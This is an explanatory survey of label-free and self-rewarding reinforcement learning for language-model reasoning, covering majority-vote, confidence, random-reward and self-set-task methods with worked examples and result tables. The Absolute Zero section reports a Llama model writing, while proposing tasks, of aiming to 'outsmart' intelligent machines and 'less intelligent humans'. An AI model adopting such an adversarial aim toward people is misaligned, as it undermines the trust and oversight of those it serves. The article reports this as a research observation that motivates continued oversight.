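# Reasoning gains from label-free and self-rewarding reinforcement learning

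## How can a model be rewarded when nobody supplies the answer?

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on problems without using their correct answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the rule normally compares the attempt with a known answer or runs it against a test. In 2025, several research groups instead computed the reward from the model's own outputs and reported that their models still improved in both subjects.

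### Training with known answers

The standard comparison for these methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a procedure that replaces the reward model, a second network that learns to score answers, with a simple verification function. A prominent example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model (one that has only been pretrained) and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A program compared the model's final answers to math problems with the correct ones, and a compiler ran its solutions to competition programming problems against prepared test cases. Another reward covered formatting, but the reasoning itself was not scored.

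In each training step, the training program samples several complete answers to each prompt from the current model, including the reasoning. These answers are called rollouts. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step. A verifier gives every rollout a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm then changes the model's weights to make rollouts with high rewards more probable.

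How far each rollout moves depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced and which scores each rollout relative to the others for the same problem. With rewards r₁ to r_G for a group of G rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also clips the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, so if all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. The formula works with any numerical rewards, so a label-free method can keep GRPO and change only the source of the rewards.

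Research on this kind of training uses two measures of accuracy. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single sampled answer is correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated it in its main experiments by sampling 16 answers to each question and taking the fraction that were right. Maj@n is the accuracy under majority voting, where the most frequent of n sampled answers is submitted. The gap between the two can be large. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached a pass@1 of 77.9%, and 86.7% with majority voting.

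Supplying the answers is expensive. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that mathematics requires experts to annotate solutions, while code requires thorough test suites and an environment to run them in. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models match or pass human experts in a field.

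### Rewards from inside and outside the model

A model can be rewarded using outside evidence even when nobody supplies an answer key. For example, finding the antiderivative of a function can be hard, but a program can check a proposed one numerically at a few sampled points without anyone knowing the solution beforehand. He et al. classify such methods as external, meaning the reward comes from something other than the model, such as a compiler or a proof checker. Absolute Zero, in which a model sets its own programming tasks and code execution checks them, also fits this category.

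An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities. Some measure agreement among rollouts, and others measure the model's confidence within a single rollout. In both cases the reward changes as the model changes, whereas a compiler applies the same test throughout training.

### Agreement: the majority vote

TTRL, short for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, trains a model on the questions of a benchmark without their answers. For each question Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts, extracted the final answer from each, and took the most frequent one as the pseudo-label. The reward for a rollout with answer yᵢ and pseudo-label y is

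R(yᵢ, y) = 1 if yᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

The pseudo-label is the most common answer among all 64 rollouts, even if it falls short of a majority. The GRPO update uses only 32 of these rollouts, which saves computation. At the next step, the updated model produces new rollouts and a new vote, so the pseudo-label can change during training.

Suppose eight rollouts answer 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 9, 15 and 20, and the correct answer is 12. The pseudo-label is 7, the most common answer, so the three rollouts that answered 7 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so GRPO's formula gives each 7 an advantage of about 1.3 and every other answer, including the two correct ones, about −0.8.

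| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 |
| 9, 15, 20 | 3 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |

Only three of the eight rewards are right, the zeros for 9, 15 and 20. The update pushes the correct answer down exactly as hard as it pushes down 20. With the true answer in hand, GRPO would have given each 12 an advantage of +1.73. (The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, a sensitivity that *OR Else* (2026) mentions; dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

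A softer vote does less damage here. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding each rollout with the share of rollouts that agree with it. In the example, the 7s would get 3/8, the 12s 2/8 and the rest 1/8. The average is 2/8, so under GRPO the correct answer, 12, would get an advantage of zero and the update would neither reinforce nor discourage it. In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) also add a bonus for answers that are infrequent but confident. Their example is a correct answer that loses by four votes to seven and so gets no reward from a plain vote.

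Every version of voting needs an answer that a program can extract and compare, such as a number in a box. Votes for most code can't be counted this way, because two correct programs for the same task can differ in almost every line. Agarwal and colleagues therefore left the voting baseline out of their coding experiments, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks also lack a usable rule for comparing answers.

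### Confidence: self-certainty and entropy

Confidence rewards skip the extraction step, because they score the probabilities behind the text and never look at what the text concludes. Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a score called self-certainty. Write pₜ for the model's next-token distribution at step t, T for the number of tokens in the rollout, V for the size of the vocabulary and U for the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Then

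self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is zero when the model rates all tokens equally likely, and it rises as the distribution becomes more uneven. Intuitor replaces r in GRPO's formula with this score, using seven rollouts per problem in the main mathematics runs. Unlike a vote, a continuous score almost always varies within the group, so seven rollouts that all reach the same answer still receive different advantages, whether that answer is right or wrong.

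Agarwal and colleagues reward low entropy instead. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and their sequence-level and token-level rewards estimate it differently:

sequence-level: r(y) = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) = log p(y)

token-level: r(y) = −Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(pₜ) = −Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j)

The sequence-level reward depends on the tokens the model sampled, and it is high when the rollout as a whole was probable. Averaged over many rollouts, it equals the negative entropy of the distribution over complete answers, so maximizing it concentrates the model on fewer answers. The token-level reward depends on the whole distribution at every step, whichever token the model sampled. Agarwal and colleagues expect the sequence-level reward to suit shorter problems with a handful of plausible solutions, and the token-level reward to suit long chains of reasoning, where a little uncertainty at each step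 can cause mistakes. Both rewards are sums of terms that are never positive, so an extra token can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Self-certainty averages over the length of the rollout, so it has no such built-in length penalty.

A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to compare entropy with self-certainty at a single step. Natural logarithms give entropy in units called nats.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty |
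|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.498, 0.498, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.72 | 2.07 |

Moving from the 70% favorite to the 97% favorite lowers entropy and raises self-certainty, so both rewards increase. In the last row, where the model splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens, entropy is high but self-certainty is nearly the same as for the 97% favorite. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends strongly on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it depends mostly on how the model divides probability among the likeliest tokens. Entropy also cannot fall below zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit.

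Confidence rewards can score code, proofs or prose, provided the trainer has access to the model's token probabilities. They also require a base model whose confidence correlates with correctness. Agarwal and colleagues call this their key assumption. They tested their rewards on a task where it seems to fail, predicting the values of particular individuals, and found almost no improvement. Voting relies on a similar assumption, that the answer a model gives most often is usually the right one.

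### The "lucky hit" argument

TTRL improved models even on hard problems, where the most frequent answer is often wrong. Zuo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing label accuracy from reward accuracy. Label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is the true answer. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward as they would have with the true answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on AIME 2024, label accuracy began at only 37%, but reward accuracy was 92%.

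The gap between label accuracy and reward accuracy comes from "lucky hits". A wrong rollout should receive a reward of zero, and it does whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. The base model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong rollouts missed the pseudo-label and received the correct reward. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same effect in a related method that uses majority-vote rewards in the model's context. On AIME 2024, its label accuracy was 16.56% and its reward accuracy was 71.71%.

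The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A reward that gives zero to every rollout could teach the model nothing, but its accuracy would equal the share of rollouts that are wrong. Since the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 started at 12.9%, that accuracy would be about 87%.

We can roughly break down the rewards by treating these figures as if they described the same 100 rollouts, although Zuo and colleagues measured pass@1 at a lower sampling temperature, which makes outputs less varied. About 17 rollouts would match the pseudo-label, 13 would be correct, and 8 would get the wrong reward. For these totals to hold, 11 correct and 6 wrong rollouts must get a reward of 1, and 2 correct and 81 wrong rollouts must get 0. So 81 of the 92 correct rewards are zeros given to wrong answers, and about a third of the positive rewards reinforce a mistake.

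In the same estimate, only 13% of the rollouts are correct, but about 65% of the rewarded ones are, so the vote selects correct answers far better than chance. That selection is a better argument for TTRL than the lucky hit, because it does more than the many easy zeros to move the model towards correct answers.

That average hides a sharp difference between problems. Every reward is correct when the pseudo-label is right, but a wrong pseudo-label rewards only wrong rollouts and gives any correct rollout a zero. Scattered answers reduce this harm less than reward accuracy suggests, because GRPO gives rare rewards larger advantages. If only 3 of 32 rollouts match a wrong pseudo-label, reward accuracy is at least 81%, but each of the three gets an advantage of about +3.1.

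*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured reward accuracy while training a smaller Qwen model on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was 94.67% at the start and 94.21% at the end. Of the errors in the final stretch of training, 82% were false positives, meaning rewards for wrong answers. Correct rollouts that go unrewarded can't outnumber false positives, because a wrong answer wins the vote only when at least as many rollouts gave it as gave the correct one. In one of the paper's examples, 18 of 32 rollouts share one wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. The vote rewards the 18 and not the 10, so only the other 4 are scored correctly.

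Lucky hits also depend on wrong answers being spread over many values, as they can be on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. When a question has only two possible answers, a wrong pseudo-label makes every reward wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this two-answer case and shows that sampling more rollouts cannot fix the problem. Extra votes remove chance variation, but they also make the result more likely to match the model's most frequent answer, even when that answer is wrong. By the paper's bound, if a model is right 30% of the time on such a question, a vote among 65 rollouts will choose the wrong answer with a probability above 99%.

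How often the majority answer is wrong depends on the problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem and found that very frequent answers were mostly correct, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were uncertain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

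## How large are the gains, and where do they come from?

Label-free rewards improved models' performance in mathematics about as much as rewards based on correct answers did, at least on the models their developers tested first. The table gives the main results from Zuo and colleagues for TTRL, Zhao and colleagues for Intuitor and a majority vote, and Agarwal and colleagues for their token-level entropy reward. Scores are percentages, and the last column shows the same model's score after training on the same problems with true answers.

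| Method and model | Training problems | Test | Before | Label-free | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The test questions | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | – |
| | The test questions | MATH500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | Similar curve |
| | The test questions | GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | – |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH training set | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| | MATH training set | LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
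| Majority vote, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH training set | MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35,000 separate problems | Average of five math tests | 24.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 (GRPO), 43.9 (RLOO) |

RLOO is similar to GRPO and compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each.

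### Test questions and separate problems

The TTRL rows show the largest gains, but TTRL trains on the test questions, so its gains are not comparable to the usual RLVR result, which uses separate problems for training and testing. Zuo and colleagues therefore also ran reinforcement learning on the MATH500 questions with their true answers, and TTRL's accuracy curve came close to the curve from that run.

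After TTRL training, the model's average single-answer accuracy (pass@1) beat the starting model's majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) on every benchmark where the two were compared. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answer every time, pass@1 would have stopped at the majority vote's accuracy. On AIME 2024, the margin looks small. The initial label accuracy of 37% is equivalent to about 11 of the 30 questions, and the final pass@1 of 40.2% to about 12. Most of the rise in pass@1 from 12.9% could therefore come from reliably giving answers that the vote had already found.

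Guessing gives 25% on GPQA, so a model that starts at 29.1% has little knowledge for a vote to bring out. Qwen3-8B started at 48.1% and rose to 53.0%.

Majority voting can work without training on the test questions. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with majority votes on MATH's separate training problems, it scored 63.6%, matching GRPO with true answers. Intuitor scored 2.4 points lower, a difference of 12 problems out of 500, but doubling its rollouts from 7 to 14 raised its score to 64.4%.

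Intuitor's lead in code is more surprising, since the model trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues think the reward transfers better because it covers the whole reasoning, not just the final answer. But the lead depends on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty one-fiftieth as strong, the LiveCodeBench score falls to 9.0%, slightly below its level before training, while MATH500 barely changes. On the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, Intuitor and GRPO score within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench.

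In the entropy comparison, training on separate problems worked about equally well with and without answers. Agarwal and colleagues got 41.6 with their sequence-level reward and 40.7 by rewarding agreement among answers. They stopped all their reinforcement learning runs early, based on performance on a validation set. This is normal practice, but it probably required some labeled problems, and it means the entropy scores don't reflect any decline that longer training might cause.

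### Format and length

Some of these gains come from learning to answer in a form the grading program can read, rather than from better reasoning. A base model hasn't learned to answer in a chat, and the program can't credit a correct answer it can't find. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive nonsense under the chat prompt of Zhao and colleagues and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It scored 71.1% after Intuitor and 74.7% after GRPO with true answers. Most of that gain must be ability the model already had but couldn't show under the prompt. Larger models also had odd starting scores. Qwen3-14B began at 48.0% on GSM8K, far below the 67.3% of the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

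Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL separately to the five difficulty levels of MATH500, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those in the middle level, which suggests that mathematical skill wasn't what held it back on the easiest ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072, so many of them probably hit the limit. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest level, answers shrank less (from 1,751 to 985 tokens) and accuracy rose less (from 22.3% to 39.2%). Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge, which may well be right. On the easy problems, much of the improvement seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit.

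Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on confidence rewards and measured the correctness and formatting of its MATH500 answers separately. Before training, 291 answers were right, but 31 of these had the wrong format. After 20 steps, 289 were right, and only one of these had the wrong format. The early gain in this run, from 260 to 288 answers that were both right and properly formatted, therefore came entirely from formatting.

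The same model's baseline score also differs between papers because of prompts, length limits and sampling settings. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Agarwal and colleagues report 43.8%. Zuo and colleagues report 46.7% in their main results and 50.6% in an appendix, where the model always picks the most likely token. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.0%. These baselines span about nine points, which makes a gain of a few points hard to interpret.

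In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards. They compared the papers' starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases and in a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting model's score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below a properly evaluated starting model. Better answer parsing, recommended temperatures, a longer output limit or a few worked examples in the prompt could bring similar gains without training. The comparison isn't perfectly even because Qwen's official scores use worked examples and many of the papers' scores may not. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt that requires no training.

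A low baseline also inflates the gain from labeled training, so the near-ties in the table still hold. But they may arise partly because both kinds of training fix the same fault.

### The starting model

The gains also depend heavily on the model. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. RLOO with true answers raised its MATH500 score from 40.6% to 52.0%, so the model had room to improve, but the two entropy rewards left the score at 41.0% and 41.6%. They suggest that Llama initially lacks some of the reasoning behaviors that Qwen models have, which makes its confidence a poor guide to correctness.

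TTRL did much better on the same Llama model, raising MATH500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, though again by training on the test questions. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran TTRL on ten models and found consistent gains on Qwen models but often none on Llama or OLMo2, an open model family. Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, report gains on MATH500 for every Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek model they tried. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement, but these results don't settle it.

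Zhang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning removes most of the benefit. Twenty steps of self-certainty training raised base Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 score from 52.4% to 58.3% but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 63.6% to 62.1%. Both entropy rewards also lowered the tuned model's score. Their explanation is that tuned models start with low entropy, so there is little useful uncertainty to remove. To test this, they averaged the weights of the base and tuned models in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the tuned model improved with training, but a blend with 20% showed little or no gain.

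TTRL's results on heavily trained models seem to contradict this. Qwen3-8B, with its long "thinking" mode off, went from 26.9% to 46.7% on AIME 2024 and from 82.3% to 89.3% on MATH500. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. But Zhang and colleagues tested only confidence rewards, leaving voting for later work, and did not train on test questions as TTRL does. Both findings could hold, because a vote can still separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is confident about each token.

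Intuitor, which uses a confidence reward, raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH500, while GRPO with true answers reached 49.4%. Zhao and colleagues could not improve the base version of that model, which stayed near zero, probably because it couldn't follow the chat format.

### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues ran a control in which the reward carried no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a separate set of problems and gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random. After 300 steps, its MATH500 score had risen by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched majority votes fixed before training raised it by 27.1, rewarding deliberately wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any boxed answer raised it by 13.8.

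Random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from true answers, and majority-vote rewards scored less than six points higher than random ones. This matters for the table because its TTRL rows and entropy row use Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A large gain on that model is weak evidence that a reward works unless the gain clearly exceeds the one from random rewards.

In a test by Zhao and colleagues, random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, the model that Intuitor improved. This partly answers the criticism that random rewards could have produced similar gains.

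Random rewards can produce gains, which Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping in GRPO. A random reward pushes each rollout's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel on average, but clipping limits them unevenly. Suppose it limits each change in a token's probability to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 5% can fall to 4% or rise to 6%. A token at 90% can fall only to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which it can't reach, so clipping never blocks an upward push. Random rewards can therefore shift the model towards tokens to which it already gives high probability. When the team removed clipping in three different ways, the steady gain disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

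Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers and predicted the output itself, because it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues found that these answers were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. During training, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same within each group, that shift would have added about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. The estimate is rough, since the model may choose code for problems that suit it.

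A prompt can produce much of this effect. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a statement that it would use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the Qwen model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt.

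When training used true answers, by contrast, the model's use of code first rose and then fell, while its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something from correct answers beyond a change of style.

### Has the model seen the test?

The gains may also come from memorization. MATH500 is older than the Qwen2.5 models, so its problems may have been in their pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites research in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of each problem's text, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the same research, only correct rewards produced stable gains on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored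 answers.

Results on newer problems are consistent with memorization. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and rewards based on true answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data, true answers had a clear advantage, and Shao and colleagues report that the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These smaller gains don't prove memorization, because the newer test may also be harder for the model.

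*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account because none of the datasets used in its training runs appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This defense is limited, since it concerns the training problems, while the reconstruction test concerns the benchmark. The paper also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy and does not exploit an informative signal. *Checking the Checkers* describes a related view that the starting model's strength matters most, because clipping is too weak to carry a learning signal and some non-Qwen models also gain. The review considers the question open, partly because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

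Models with public training data, such as OLMo-2, offer a better test because anyone can search the data for leaked problems. Intuitor raised an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH500, almost the same as GRPO's 37.4%.

In the 2025 version of their work on one-shot entropy minimization, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, and directly minimized the entropy of its answers. Its MATH500 score rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. Ten steps on one problem can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The procedure wasn't fully label-free, because the team needed an answer key to pick a problem that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Average scores also varied by as much as a factor of two across 16 random seeds with identical settings, and the team chose a training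 temperature that favored high peak scores. Llama-3.1-8B gained only about one point on average across six benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost half a point.

The version of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding for a 7-billion-parameter model that the team pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. Such gains therefore don't require memorized test problems, although memorization may still inflate Qwen's gains. The paper describes the method as reshaping the model's probabilities more than as learning in the usual sense.

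*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) uses random rewards to investigate what a model can already do. When two starting models trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. In another experiment, an OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens, and placing an instruction to solve a math problem before the strings changed the outcome. The paper proposes that a prompt can draw out useful behavior the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce. On this account, neither leaked answers nor Qwen's habit of writing code is essential, but the model must be able to produce the useful behavior before training starts.

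## What changes when the model sets its own problems and a program checks them?

TTRL, Intuitor and entropy minimization all need problems that people have written. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had the model write small Python tasks and then solve them. An executor, a program that runs code, checks both the tasks and the answers. The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is actually correct, so this is RLVR on tasks the model sets itself.

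### How the loop works

Each task is built around a program, an input and the output the program returns for that input. Suppose the model proposes the following program with the input [1, 2, 3, 4]:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

The executor runs it and gets 6, the sum of the even numbers. This one program can supply all three types of task.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must produce | How the executor checks it |
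|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction (predict the output) | The program and [1, 2, 3, 4] | 6 | Compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction (find an input) | The program and 6 | [1, 2, 3, 4], [6] or any other input that gives 6 | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction (infer the program) | Pairs such as [1, 2, 3, 4] → 6 and [5] → 0, with a short message | A program | Runs it on hidden pairs such as [7, 8] → 8 |

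The hidden pairs catch a program that merely lists the visible answers.

The executor accepts a task only if its program runs without errors, uses no banned modules and gives the same output when run twice. Accepted tasks are stored in a buffer. For a new deduction or abduction task, the model receives six stored examples and an instruction to write something different. For a new induction task, it receives a stored program and writes new inputs and a message. The team started with a single program, which returns its input unchanged, and the base model generated the rest of the first buffer before training.

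The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. The proposer's reward depends on difficulty. The model attempts each proposed task eight times, and if s is the share of attempts that succeed, a valid proposal earns

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A task solved in two of eight attempts has s = 0.25 and earns 0.75. A task solved only once earns the maximum, 0.875. Nearly impossible tasks usually earn nothing because all eight attempts fail. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at about 0.65 when p is about 26%.

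"Zero data" means this stage uses no human-written problems or answers beyond the starting program, and the correct answers come from running code in Python. The base model has already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and people wrote the prompts that ask for difficult tasks.

### Results by model and subject

The table gives average scores, in percent, on three coding tests and six mathematics tests. The averages for Qwen2.5-14B are calculated from its individual scores.

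| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Math before | Math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 | 58.2 | 28.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

Mathematics improved more than code in every model, although all the training tasks were code. Among the coder models, the gain in mathematics grew with model size, but the gain in code did not. The 14B coder's 22.8-point gain in mathematics is partly due to its low starting score, which was below even the 7B coder's. The ordinary 14B model started about eight points higher and finished only one point lower. Its average code score rose slightly, but its score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, fell from 78.0%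 to 70.7%.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that their 7B coder model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model trained on curated problems, by 1.8 points averaged over code and mathematics. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rather than a coder model, so it is fairer to group the results by starting model.

| Starting model | Training problems | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
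| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-set (Absolute Zero) | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 curated, mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-set (Absolute Zero) | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated, code (AceCoder-Rule) | 60.0 | 28.5 |

When training started from the ordinary model, self-set tasks worked about as well as the smaller curated set. They worked less well than the larger set, mainly in mathematics. When training started from the coder model, self-set tasks beat curated coding problems by 10.6 points in mathematics. On Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleRL-Zoo scored slightly higher than training on self-set tasks in both subjects. So self-set tasks can roughly replace curated ones, but these results don't show that they are generally better.

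The team tested the parts of the method on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on deduction alone cut the mathematics score from 38.4 to 32.0, removing only induction cut it to 33.3, and removing stored examples from the proposer's prompt cut it to 33.1. Training the solver but not the proposer gave 36.0, so most of the gain came from solving checked tasks, and learning to propose better ones added little. None of these tests replaced the executor's check with a vote or a random reward, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on correct verification. This is a serious gap given how much random rewards helped some Qwen models.

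In the Llama run, the team also flagged some reasoning as a safety concern and called it an "uh-oh moment". While proposing a task, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model had been prompted to write a puzzle that would be hard for a test subject, so it may have been exaggerating the assignment, and the statement is weak evidence of a hostile goal. But the executor checks only tasks and answers, and the reward doesn't penalize such reasoning. The team saw several cases and concluded that this kind of training still needs oversight.

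### R-Zero: self-set questions with a majority vote

An executor limits a model to tasks that a program can check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit by returning to the majority vote. The method trains two copies of a base model in turn. A Challenger writes mathematics questions, and a Solver learns from them using its own majority answers as pseudo-labels.

The Challenger's reward for a question is highest when half of the Solver's ten sampled answers agree. If a is the share of answers that match the most frequent one, the reward is 1 − 2|a − 1/2|, minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Before the penalty, five matching answers give a reward of 1, eight give 0.4 and ten give 0. The Solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree. Absolute Zero bases its reward on how often the solver is right, but a measures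 only how often the Solver's answers agree, so a question with no valid answer can receive the full reward.

At first this works well. Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, while Absolute Zero reached 46.4 on the same tests. On Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero reached 53.7 and Absolute Zero 52.7. R-Zero may score higher because it trains directly on mathematics, while Absolute Zero trains on code.

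Huang and colleagues checked the 4B model's pseudo-labels against reference answers from Google's Gemini and found that accuracy fell from 71.0% in the first round to 48.8% in the third and 42.2% in the fourth. The model's score still rose until the third round, then fell. A 0.6B model's score peaked in the first round. They doubt that wrong labels fully explain the declines, because the 0.6B model began to decline after a round with 70.6% accurate labels, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. They suggest that training only on self-made data also reduces diversity and amplifies the model's biases.

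The problem was worse when one model filled both roles. Its score fell after the first round, and its label accuracy was only 32.6% by the third. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its answers come from the executor, so the model's mistakes can't pass into them in this way.

### Do self-set tasks stay useful?

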